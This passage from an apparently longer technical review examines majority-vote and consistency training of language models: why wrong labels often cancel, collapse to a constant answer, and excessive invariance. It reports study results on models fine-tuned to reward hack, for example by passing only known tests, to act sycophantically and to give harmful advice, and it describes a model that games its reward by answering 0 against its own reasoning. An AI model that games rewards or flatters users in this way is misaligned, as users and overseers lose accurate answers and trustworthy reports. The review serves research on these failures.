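If the population majority is right ($B = 0$), the label is wrong only when sampling goes astray, so $U = V$. If it is wrong ($B = 1$), the label is right only when sampling goes astray, so $U = 1 - V$. An inequality due to Hoeffding limits the sampling error:

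$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

It shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but $B$ does not depend on $m$ at all.

Suppose a model says "Amsterdam" 60% of the time and "The Hague" otherwise. The majority of 15 samples is Amsterdam if at least 8 of them are, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{15-k} \approx 0.79.$$

If the model says "Canberra" only 40% of the time, the majority answer from 15 samples is "Canberra" with probability 21%. With 101 samples, this probability falls to 2%, while for a model that says "Canberra" 60% of the time it rises to 98%. Hoeffding's inequality gives much looser upper limits on the sampling error, the chance that the majority answer differs from the model's more likely answer. The limits are 74% for 15 samples and 13% for 101, compared with true values of 21% and 2%.

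The last column of the next table applies this to 100 questions, 70 like the Dutch one and 30 like the Australian one.

| Samples per question | Majority right if $\rho = 0.6$ | Majority right if $\rho = 0.4$ | Wrong labels in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 46 |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 39 |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 31 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 30 |

Taking more samples makes the majority label depend less on chance. With 15 samples, a trainer who repeated the procedure would get "The Hague" as the Dutch label about one time in five, so whether the label is right depends partly on the draw. With 101 samples, it hardly depends on the draw. But for the Australian question, the extra samples only make the wrong label more certain.

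The two-answer assumption often makes majority voting look less reliable than it is. If a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with well under half of the votes. Suppose a model asked for the capital of the Netherlands says "Amsterdam" 40% of the time and names six other cities 10% of the time each. With 101 samples, Amsterdam will almost always get the most votes. If the other 60% all goes to The Hague, Amsterdam loses 98% of the time. The result therefore depends on how concentrated the model's wrong answers are. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they sometimes concentrate on one answer, particularly on complex reasoning tasks, where the majority may reflect a systematic bias.

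The formula also assumes independent samples. This holds for repeated sampling from a fixed model, but not for votes across different wordings of a question, because similar wordings tend to produce similar answers. Fifteen paraphrases may therefore provide much less information than fifteen independent samples.

### Agreement up, accuracy down

Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on several models and benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of 32 sampled answers before and after training. AIME25 is a set of 30 competition problems, which are harder than the 83 in AMC. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice benchmark, and the table covers only its mathematics questions.

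| Model | AIME25 | AMC | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.8 → collapsed | 22.0 → 33.6 | 50.7 → 62.3 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.4 → 3.3 | 34.3 → 44.8 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 → 17.4 | 43.1 → 52.7 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 72.4 → 76.1 |

In the smallest model's run on AIME25, nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start and stayed that way. The share of samples that agreed with the majority answer still rose throughout training and approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. All four training methods in the study, including the researchers' own, collapsed on this model and benchmark.

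The run is an extreme case, because at 0.8% accuracy a majority vote has almost no correct answers to pick. But low accuracy alone does not explain the failures. The smallest model started at 22.0% on AMC and improved by half, but it started at 39.5% on MMLU-Pro and lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute failures to repeated training on wrong population majorities. Training may have done more harm on MMLU-Pro because a weak model may favour a particular option letter, which concentrates its mistakes on one answer. On AMC, a wrong calculation could produce almost any number.

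The researchers' method trains more cautiously on questions with narrow votes, where a new sample might change the label. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, it raised the smallest model's accuracy from 39.5% to 45.3%. These results suggest that sampling error causes some of the harm, although the method also includes a safeguard against forgetting earlier answers. But the method cannot detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin, since such a vote looks like a reliable one. Wang and colleagues say that nobody can generally identify a wrong population majority without outside information.

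### When wrong labels cancel

Training on wrong majority answers should lower accuracy on those questions, but in many experiments it doesn't. Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch of questions. Each training step computes the parameter change for each question in the batch and applies the sum. Because all questions share the same parameters, each one affects the answers to the others.

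With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label on the Australian question therefore hardly affects the answer to that question directly. The effect of the wrong labels depends on whether they push the parameters in a common direction across the batch.

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the update that verified labels would give and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update from majority labels. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

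$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The first part points in the right direction, and $\beta$ measures how much of the step is lost, which has much the same effect as a lower learning rate. The second, $E_\perp$, is at right angles to the right direction and leads the model astray. Its size relative to the correct update, $R$, satisfies

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon N - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (N-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

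Here $N$ is the number of questions in the batch, $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions whose majority label is wrong, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one question's error and of its correct update. The coherence $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between the correct updates for two different questions, and $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between their errors. Alignment is zero when the updates point in unrelated directions and one when they point the same way.

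The formula works like a random walk. A walker who takes a hundred steps in random directions typically ends up about ten steps from the start, rather than the hundred they would cover by walking in one direction. Similarly, errors without a common direction partly cancel, while correct updates add up because they share a direction.

As an example, let 30% of the labels be wrong, let errors and correct updates be the same size, and let the correct updates have a coherence of 0.02. With no lost step ($\beta = 0$), $R$ gives the angle between the actual and the correct update:

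| Coherence of the errors | 256 questions in the batch | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (incoherent) | 12.5° | 2° |
| 0.04 (coherent) | 24° | 23° |

A larger batch removes the misdirection almost completely when the errors are incoherent, even though 30% of the labels are still wrong, but it barely helps when they are coherent.

Real majority-vote errors were nearly incoherent. For Qwen3-4B, correct updates had a coherence of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The errors had coherences of 0.0004 and 0.0002 on the same two groups, about the same as for a random reward. Wilson and colleagues also estimated the cosine between the expected majority-vote update and the expected verified update, which is 1 if they point the same way. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.997 and 1.013, and the values above 1 were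 due to sampling error. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update in the first training batch even raised the expected accuracy on 82% of the 76 questions whose own majority was wrong.

To test whether the pattern of errors matters more than their number, the researchers corrupted verified labels in two ways. One flipped a share of the labels at random. The other flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

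| Reward | Responses rewarded wrongly | Cosine with the verified update |
|---|---|---|
| Verified labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Verified labels, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Verified labels, more flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Verified labels, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

With 31% of labels flipped by the shared rule, training would push the model slightly away from the truth. Flipping the same number at random only shrinks the training steps, multiplying them by $1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the probability that each label is flipped.

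### How far this explains the gains

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on about 29,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with verified ones, and tested it on other problems. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, or 19.7%. Drawing new samples from the same model changes a wrong majority to a right one only 7.3% of the time. Training also turned fewer right majorities wrong than resampling alone would. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

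The equivalence holds for single updates but not for a whole training run. On all of MATH-500, the majority answer over 64 samples was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after 20 steps with majority-vote rewards, and 84.5% after 20 steps with verified rewards. Doubling the batch did not close the gap. Majority-vote training mainly made single answers more like the majority, which raised their accuracy by 23.7 points. The majority's accuracy rose by only 2.6 points, much less than the 18.8 points in the TTRL result, which came from training on the test problems themselves.

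Part of the gap may come from errors building up. Over nine training steps, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than a random walk would, but much more slowly than the correct updates. Labels also had to come from the current model. Majority labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate, but the update kept only 63% of its correct part with them, compared with 98% with current labels.

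The results also call for caution because the training runs used a single model and lasted 26 steps. Other researchers have found that Qwen models improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. The main comparison left out the 92 of 256 questions on which all samples earned the same verified reward, usually because all were wrong. With those questions included, the estimated cosine was still close to 1 (0.985), but the relative size of the misdirection in a single batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

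The theory may explain why the AIME25 run failed. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the direction shared by correct updates starts to outweigh the rest at about 37 to 66 questions per batch, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues had only 30 AIME25 problems, used 24 per batch, and planned to go through them 240 times. With so few problems in a batch, errors on one had little chance to cancel against errors on others, and they could accumulate over repeated passes. There were also almost no correct votes to supply a good direction, which probably mattered most, because the 7-billion-parameter model improved on the same 30 problems.

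Shared learning may also explain the HellaSwag result, where Qwen2.5-3B ended up far more accurate than its original majority labels. If the wrong labels were wrong for unrelated reasons, the correct ones could have taught the model to do the task better overall. Hejabi and colleagues did not measure coherence, so this is a guess.

### When agreement tracks truth

Majority training leads to the truth most reliably when the most frequent answer is right for many of the questions and the mistakes on the rest have little in common. The second condition can fail if, for example, a model tends to name a country's largest city as its capital. It will say Sydney for Australia, Istanbul for Turkey, Toronto for Canada and Auckland for New Zealand. These answers are all wrong for the same reason, so rewarding them strengthens that rule, and the model could start to get other capitals wrong that it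 used to know. The rule also gives Amsterdam for the Netherlands, so the training would make a right answer more stable for a bad reason. If the model had instead confused each capital with an unrelated city, the errors would be more likely to cancel out.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority training to do worst on questions where many people share a misconception, since models learn from what people write. They also expect it to fail when the same questions are repeated so often that errors accumulate. A trainer can reduce the second risk by using many varied questions and taking new votes from the current model.

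Nearly all the evidence that errors cancel comes from mathematics, where solving one problem can improve the reasoning that another needs. Capital cities are separate facts, so training on other questions can at most help a model retrieve a capital it has already stored, for instance by teaching it to read questions more carefully. Shared learning is therefore likely to help less with factual recall, where the question-by-question analysis of Wang and colleagues is probably the better guide.

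Several methods try to improve the labels. Hejabi and colleagues skip questions on which no answer wins more than half of the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) argues that voting amplifies noise when the consensus is weak. It sets a strict threshold for treating an answer as right and adds negative labels, which mark answers as wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, so that a correct answer can beat a more popular wrong one. Because the tool is a source of truth outside the model, these labels depend on the facts in a way that labels from a vote alone do not.

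Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, use the model's reasoning as well as its final answers. They sample several solutions to a problem and check, after each step of a solution, whether the model gives that solution's final answer a higher probability than the answers other solutions reached. In correct solutions, the model tends to favour the final answer early and consistently, while in incorrect ones it wavers for longer. Training Llama 3.2 3B with a reward based on this pattern, plus a bonus for exploring unusual reasoning, brought it to 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for training on verified answers. The pattern is additional evidence of correctness, but it still comes from the model, which may reason towards a misconception without wavering.

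Excluding weak majorities mostly removes labels that depend on chance in sampling. It keeps the wrong labels that the model gives nearly every time, as on WiC, where almost every question had a clear majority. To find these errors, a trainer needs verified answers to at least a sample of similar questions. By comparing majority labels with verified ones, Hejabi and colleagues flagged WiC, CB and WSC as risky, but they also flagged HellaSwag, where the training worked well.

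## When does consistency training reinforce wrong answers?

Training that rewards agreement can make a model's answers worse in two ways. The model may give the same answer to every question, which earns full reward because all its samples match, but loses the answers it used to get right. Or it may still respond to each question but increasingly give the wrong answer it already favoured, which makes that mistake harder to correct but can leave its other answers unchanged. The agreement rate rises in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The collapse that Wang and colleagues saw on AIME25 fits either explanation.

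### How rewarding the majority changes an answer

Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital 32 times and answers "Sydney" 20 times and "Canberra" 12 times. Each "Sydney" earns a reward of 1 and each "Canberra" earns 0, so the average is 0.625. Reinforcement learning changes an answer's probability in proportion to its reward minus this average.

| Samples that say "Sydney" | Push on each "Sydney" | Push on each "Canberra" |
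|---|---|---|
| 20 of 32 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 28 of 32 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 32 of 32 | 0 | none sampled |

Once the model is unanimous, the reward on this question no longer changes anything. Only training on other questions could bring "Canberra" back.

A model that answers "0" to every question also earns a reward of 1 every time, so training doesn't change it. The average reward equals the share of samples that match the majority answer, so a model gains more by switching to a constant answer when its samples disagree more. Switching adds 0.1 if 90% of the samples match, but 0.8 if only 20% match, as may happen on a hard problem with scattered wrong answers. Hard questions should therefore make collapse to a constant answer more likely.

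### One answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of training long enough to see it fail. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and was rewarded for each one that matched the majority answer. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on verified answers and tested both on competition problems from outside the training sets.

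On 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and 919 older AIME problems, the majority reward did about as well as verified answers and roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with verified answers. But it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level eventually reached with verified answers, and then fell sharply. Training on MATH also collapsed if it went through the problems more than twice.

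When accuracy fell on DAPO, the reward and the model's divergence from its original version both jumped. The model had begun to write a string of almost random words followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem. The training included a penalty for this divergence, but its weight of 0.001 was evidently too small to prevent the collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on the test questions themselves, as in TTRL, and accuracy did not collapse. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer per problem, after which the reward no longer changed its answers. They conjecture that collapse is more likely with a large training set because it keeps supplying new problems on which the samples disagree. A rule that works on every problem, such as always giving the same answer, would then earn more reward than settling each problem separately.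 Even on a small set, the model's final answers are right only where the majority answer was right when it settled.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same failure in other models and caught one of them in the act. They trained models on 1,024 mathematics or science problems, using the majority of 16 samples as the label. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while and collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846 it was still reasoning sensibly:

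- One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water. The model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 g of sucrose, and gave 0 as its final answer.
- Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against a friction of $k$ times its speed. The model derived the correct formula, $\tau_0/k$, and again gave 0 as its final answer.

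Both responses earned the full reward of 1 because every sample ended in 0. The reward depended only on final answers, so the model was not penalized for contradicting its own working. Shafayat and colleagues' model, by contrast, had stopped producing meaningful reasoning. A model's answers can therefore collapse whether or not it loses the underlying ability, and a test that grades only answers cannot distinguish these cases.

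A model that always answers 0 will sometimes be right. When the correct answer is 0, the model gives it under every rewording of the question, so it counts as a success in robust accuracy. But the model would also answer 0 to neighbouring questions where that is false, so its correct answer is unsafe if we define the basis for the answer broadly enough to include those questions.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the only model Rahman and colleagues tested that improved under the majority reward without later failing. Its developers had trained it on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical material. Llama 3.2 3B got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. The researchers had removed problems that a model solved in none or all of 16 attempts, so impossible questions did not cause these failures. Mathematical training does not always prevent failure, since a larger version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B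 collapsed on DAPO.

### Learning a favourite mistake

To study entrenched mistakes separately, a researcher needs wrong labels that match a model's usual mistakes but vary between questions, so that giving the same answer every time earns little reward. Rahman and colleagues used such labels in an experiment on noisy rewards. They took 2,048 problems with verified answers and replaced some of those answers with the model's most frequent mistake on that problem, found by sampling 96 responses to each. They varied the share of problems with a wrong label and tested the models on other problems.

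With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% of the labels wrong, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors of this kind mostly cancel. At 50%, Llama's test results fell in both subjects, and Qwen's fell on graph puzzles, a kind of task that was rare in its earlier training.

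Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same whatever the share of wrong labels, so it learned its own most common wrong answers about as easily as correct ones. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign of memorising, and a run with verified answers to only eight problems supports them. In that run, Llama came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps and had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 by then. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. A model that can quickly memorise any answer is a poor candidate for training on its own votes, because how easily it learns a label does not indicate whether the label is right.

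These labels stayed fixed throughout training. Under a majority reward, the model would also keep producing new labels, and Llama did no better with that reward.

### Training models that already misbehave

It is hard to know in advance which mistakes are widespread in ordinary models, so Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, created the faults themselves in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want. The researchers fine-tuned models to misbehave in one known way, applied consistency training, and measured whether the misbehaviour became more or less common. They made 108 such models from seven open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and carried out 602 runs.

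Each model had one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking.** The model earns a good score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that only passes the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment.** The model learns from examples of risky financial advice and then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well.
- **Spurious correlation.** The model learns from restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a positive rating, and continues to rely on the word when the pattern no longer holds.
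- **Sycophancy.** The model sees about 20 examples in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. It then also confirms wrong proposals, such as 8 for the numbers 48 and 18 (the answer is 6).

Sycophancy is the example most relevant to wrong answers. The model has learned one rule, to confirm what the user says. This rule was right in every training example, but it produces a different false answer for each mistaken user.

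Five of the seven methods have the model label new prompts and then fine-tune it on the labels:

| Method | How it produces the label |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Sample three responses and keep the one with the highest average log-probability |
| Diverse decoding | Generate responses by three different procedures and let a separate ranking model choose |
| Multi-view consistency | Answer plainly, step by step and in a structured format; keep the plain answer if it matches at least one of the others |
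| Self-refinement | Write a draft, then ask the model to improve it |
| Self-rewarding | Have the model score its own response from 0 to 5 and attach the score |

The other two are BCT and ACT, which train the model to treat a cued prompt like a clean one. The table below shows the rate of each fault before consistency training, the share of runs in which the rate fell, and the average change in percentage points.

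| Fault | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Five labelling methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training is not neutral. It mostly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, increased sycophancy, and had no regular effect on spurious correlations. Individual runs varied a great deal. For example, diverse decoding cut reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

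The 25% may exaggerate how regularly the training did harm, because runs that left the sycophancy rate unchanged do not count as falls, and a model that already agreed with every wrong proposal could not get worse. The increase was also concentrated in one model. Under the five labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 in the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. By subtraction, the other three models in the smaller size range averaged a rise of less than one point.

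The large improvements from ACT and BCT may also partly reflect a loss of general ability. After these methods, the models scored about 28% and 26% respectively on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. After the five labelling methods, they scored about 52%. A model that has lost most of its general ability will also be worse at cheating. The study's tables of general ability don't fully agree with each other, and the fine-tuning that created the faults may have caused some of that loss, but it is still hard to credit the improvements from ACT and BCT to consistency alone.

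Africa and Mani attribute the rise in sycophancy under ACT and BCT to the training target. Irpan and colleagues started from normal models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly free of sycophancy, while Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic. That would be another form of BCT's false-target problem. However, the clean prompt in Africa and Mani's printed example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no opinion to agree with. The general loss of ability may explain that case better, since a model that can no longer do the calculation has little basis for rejecting the user's claim.

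### When picking the best response picks the worst

Several of these methods generate multiple responses and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that if the probability of a fault never decreases as the score rises, the selected response is faulty at least as often as a random one, and its fault rate never falls as the number of candidates grows. If that probability never increases with the score, the selected response is faulty at most as often as a random one, and more candidates never raise its fault rate.

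The proof has three steps:

1. The highest of $k$ independent scores is at most $t$ only if all of them are, so $P(S_{\max} \le t) = P(S \le t)^k \le P(S \le t)$. Taking more candidates moves the top score upwards.
2. The selected response is faulty with probability $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})]$, while a random response is faulty with probability $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S)]$.
3. If $\eta$ rises with the score, moving the score upwards raises the average of $\eta$. If $\eta$ falls with the score, it lowers the average.

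The proof also holds if "faulty" means "false". Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are false, and half of its answers get a high confidence score. The table shows how often the selected answer is false, depending on how confidence relates to truth.

| Candidates | High scores 70% false, low scores 50% | Both 60% false | High scores 50% false, low scores 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
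| 3 | 67.5% | 60% | 52.5% |
| 16 | 70% | 60% | 50% |

If a model is most confident about its misconceptions, training it on its most confident answers makes it repeat them more often. One round of selection can move the error rate no further than that of the top-scoring answers, which is 70% or 50% here. Repeated rounds could move it further, because each one changes the model that produces the next candidates.

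One could therefore predict the direction of the effect before training by measuring $\eta$ on a few hundred graded responses. In the experiments, though, $\eta$ usually varied by less than ten percentage points between low and high scores. The proposition predicts almost no effect from selection when $\eta$ varies this little, yet the faults changed substantially. The researchers infer that something else was responsible.

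### The effect of labelling by itself

Africa and Mani tested this by removing the selection. On Llama 3.1 8B with reward hacking, they varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16. A single candidate, with no selection at all, reduced reward hacking about as much as larger numbers did, or more. The reported reduction for self-rewarding was 22% with one candidate and 7% with sixteen, and for self-confidence 17% and 10%. (It is unclear whether these are percentage points. In a related experiment with the same stated starting rate of 23%, one reported reduction was 39%, which cannot be.)

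They then fine-tuned four models on their own single most probable response to each prompt, which they call greedy self-training. It reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment in 80%, by 0.8 points. Most of the consistency methods did no better, but diverse decoding and BCT clearly beat it on reward hacking, by 29 and 34 points in paired comparisons. Chua and colleagues' control for BCT had given a similar result.

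The researchers call the cause a distributional shift, meaning that the labels as a whole differ from what the model would otherwise produce, whichever candidate wins. Part of the shift probably comes from how the labels are sampled. A model fine-tuned on a faithful sample of its own responses has nothing to learn, because the cross-entropy is already at its minimum on average. But these methods mostly sample at a low temperature, which makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. Training on those samples would then make a fault less frequent if it takes many forms and more frequent if it always takes the same form.

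This matches what Africa and Mani saw in the labels. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, while reward hacks varied from repeating a question many times to guessing the test cases. Labels from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model also diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, but a comparison of two models is only indirect evidence of how stable a fault is within one. Another problem for this account is greedy self-training. It always takes the most common response, so it should have increased sycophancy the most, but it changed sycophancy by −0.7 points.

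Greedy self-training did not increase sycophancy but most consistency methods did, so Africa and Mani suspect that scoring, selecting and refining caused the increase. The evidence is suggestive, since only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than greedy self-training in paired comparisons, by 7.2 points. Most of the methods also sampled at a higher temperature than greedy self-training, which may explain part of the gap. Self-refinement is a cleaner comparison because it starts from the same greedy response, and it increased sycophancy by 7.8 points.

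The effect of consistency training may depend on model size. None of the ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models reduced reward hacking, which rose by 23 points on average, but all ten reduced emergent misalignment. Larger models may reward hack more uniformly, which would make the fault more stable. This evidence is preliminary because there was only one run per combination of model and method, but it suggests that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

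Training could improve a model on one fault and still make it worse in other ways. On StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The faults were artificial, and language models judged many of the results, so the figures for ordinary models could differ.

### Remedies that reuse the model's own judgement

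Giving the same answer to every problem is the easier failure to prevent without outside help. Shafayat and colleagues collected the original model's majority answers once, before training, and used them as fixed labels throughout. Training was stable and reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary majority reward did at its peak. Fixed labels prevent a constant answer because they differ between problems. If 3% of the labels are "0", a model that always answers "0" gets an average reward of 0.03, instead of the 1 it would get from the ordinary majority reward. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the untrained model gave a weaker signal than fresh ones, so a model trained on fixed labels may learn less.

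The same researchers also trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, defined as the problems on which the model's samples agreed most. Accuracy kept improving through three passes over these problems and ended close to the accuracy reached by training on the full set with verified answers. We would expect this if switching to a constant answer raises the reward less when the samples already agree.

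Neither method corrects a mistake that the model makes consistently. The original model's majority answer to the Australian question is still "Sydney", and if the model is confident in that answer, the question looks easy. A strict consensus threshold, such as the one in *What If Consensus Lies?*, has the same limit. It also cannot stop a model from giving the same answer to every question, since the votes for that answer are unanimous. That method's negative labels come from the model's own votes too.

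Comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer might catch cases like the one where the model answered 0 to every problem. Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether the reasoning supported the answer, and their rubric would have flagged both of those responses. They used the judgements only to analyse training, not in the reward. The check wouldn't catch a misconception that the model can argue for.

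### Remedies that bring in outside evidence

The easiest way to use verified answers is to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and measured accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so stopping at the peak on any one of them kept almost all the gain. Early stopping prevents the collapse but doesn't correct mistakes the model has already learned.

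A model can also receive outside evidence before the training on agreement begins. Rahman and colleagues prepared several versions of Llama 3.2 3B and then trained them with a majority reward on mathematics. They fine-tuned some versions on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems, keeping only examples with correct final answers, and others on the final solutions alone. Before fine-tuning, they trained some versions on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

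The version with worked reasoning improved modestly under the majority reward, and much more when it had also seen the extra text. Versions that had seen only final solutions did not benefit from the majority reward, even after the extra text, and neither did the standard instruction-following model. The experiment covered one small model and one subject, but it suggests that the model's ability before training matters more than the reward. This agrees with Hejabi and colleagues' results, where voting helped most on the tasks the model could already do.

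Africa and Mani's comparison of two versions of Llama points to a similar remedy for sycophancy. Sycophancy increased in the base model, but the instruction-following version, which had been trained on human preferences, resisted the increase. Africa and Mani advise removing such stable faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

Correcting a confident misconception during training requires a check whose result overrides the vote. The tool verification described in the previous section works for mathematics, where a program can check a calculation. Checking which city is a country's capital would require something like a reliable reference work, and a trainer who has one could use its answers directly as labels.

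An outside judge helps much less if it cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. Africa and Mani replaced the model's own scores with those of Skywork-Reward-V2, a separate model trained to rate responses, and used them to pick the best of several candidates. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 points on average.

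## Can a model become too invariant?

Consistency training can entrench mistakes that a model already makes. It can also create new ones by teaching the model to ignore a difference between two questions that changes the right answer. Researchers call this excessive invariance. The agreement rate cannot reveal it, because a model that ignores too much still gives consistent answers.

### When the training pair is wrong

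*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of problems that differ by one phrase. Two cars set off at the same time from cities 300 km apart, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours (about 2.3 hours) if they drive towards each other, but never meet if they drive away from each other.

Suppose a paraphrase filter accepts these problems as two wordings of one question. One model gives the right answer to each problem a probability of 0.9. The table compares its loss with that of a model that ignores the phrase and gives "2.3 hours" a probability of 0.9 on both problems.

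| Training method | Loss if both answers are right | Loss if both answers are "2.3 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric KL divergence between the two answers | 1.76 | 0 |
| Average cross-entropy, with "2.3 hours" as the label for both | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Copying the first problem's answer onto the second | 2.08 | 0.33 |

All three losses are higher for the model that gets both problems right, so training pushes it towards the mistake. Giving each problem its own verified answer reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If the trainer adds the cross-entropy on those answers to the symmetric KL divergence and weights the two equally, the total is lowest when the model gives each right answer a probability of only 0.67. A trainer who had both answers would probably notice that they differ and drop the pair.

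Zhao and colleagues' checks showed that filters let some bad pairs through. A filter that measures similarity is weak protection here because the two problems share nearly all their words. Yes-or-no questions are especially risky. For example, "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" concern the same finding but have opposite correct answers.

### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

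Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before they studied it in language models. These classifiers are best known for the opposite weakness, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip the label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could change what almost any handwritten digit or photograph showed without changing the network's hidden activations. They attributed this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which gives a network little reason to use other features once it has found some that predict the training labels.

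Training a model to ignore small changes can also make it ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to keep their label under any small change to the input were more likely than classifiers without that training to keep it when the true label had changed.

A classifier can become too invariant for a geometric reason. Treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, where a boundary separates the images that people read as a 3 from those they read as an 8. Suppose a particular 3 is 2 units from the boundary, and training makes the classifier give the same label everywhere within 3 units of it. Some of the images in that region are 8s, and the classifier must call them 3s. With a radius of 1 these errors disappear, but a change of size 1.5 may now flip the label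 of an image that is still a 3. A radius of 2 would suit this image but would be too large for one that is 0.5 units from the boundary. Distance in pixels is also a poor guide to meaning, since shifting a 3 sideways moves it a long way in this space without changing what it shows.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the trade-off in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using classifiers with mathematically proven robustness. They found small changes that altered what people saw in an image but, as the proof guaranteed, did not change the classifier's label. They traced the problem to the datasets, which contain features that predict the label too robustly. A classifier that relies on such a feature can ignore real changes and still score well on the benchmark.

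The distance between two questions, like the distance between two images, is a poor guide to whether they should get the same answer. Replacing "towards" with "away from" barely changes a question's wording but completely changes its answer, while two wordings of the question about the Dutch capital may share hardly any words.

### Small edits that change the answer

A tester can detect excessive invariance by making small edits that change the right answer and checking whether the model's answer changes too. Yan and colleagues built a Chinese benchmark of this kind, RoR-Bench. Their annotators collected simple puzzles, mostly at elementary-school level, and changed a condition in each so that the puzzle needed a completely different solution. GPT-4o graded the answers to 158 pairs of text problems.

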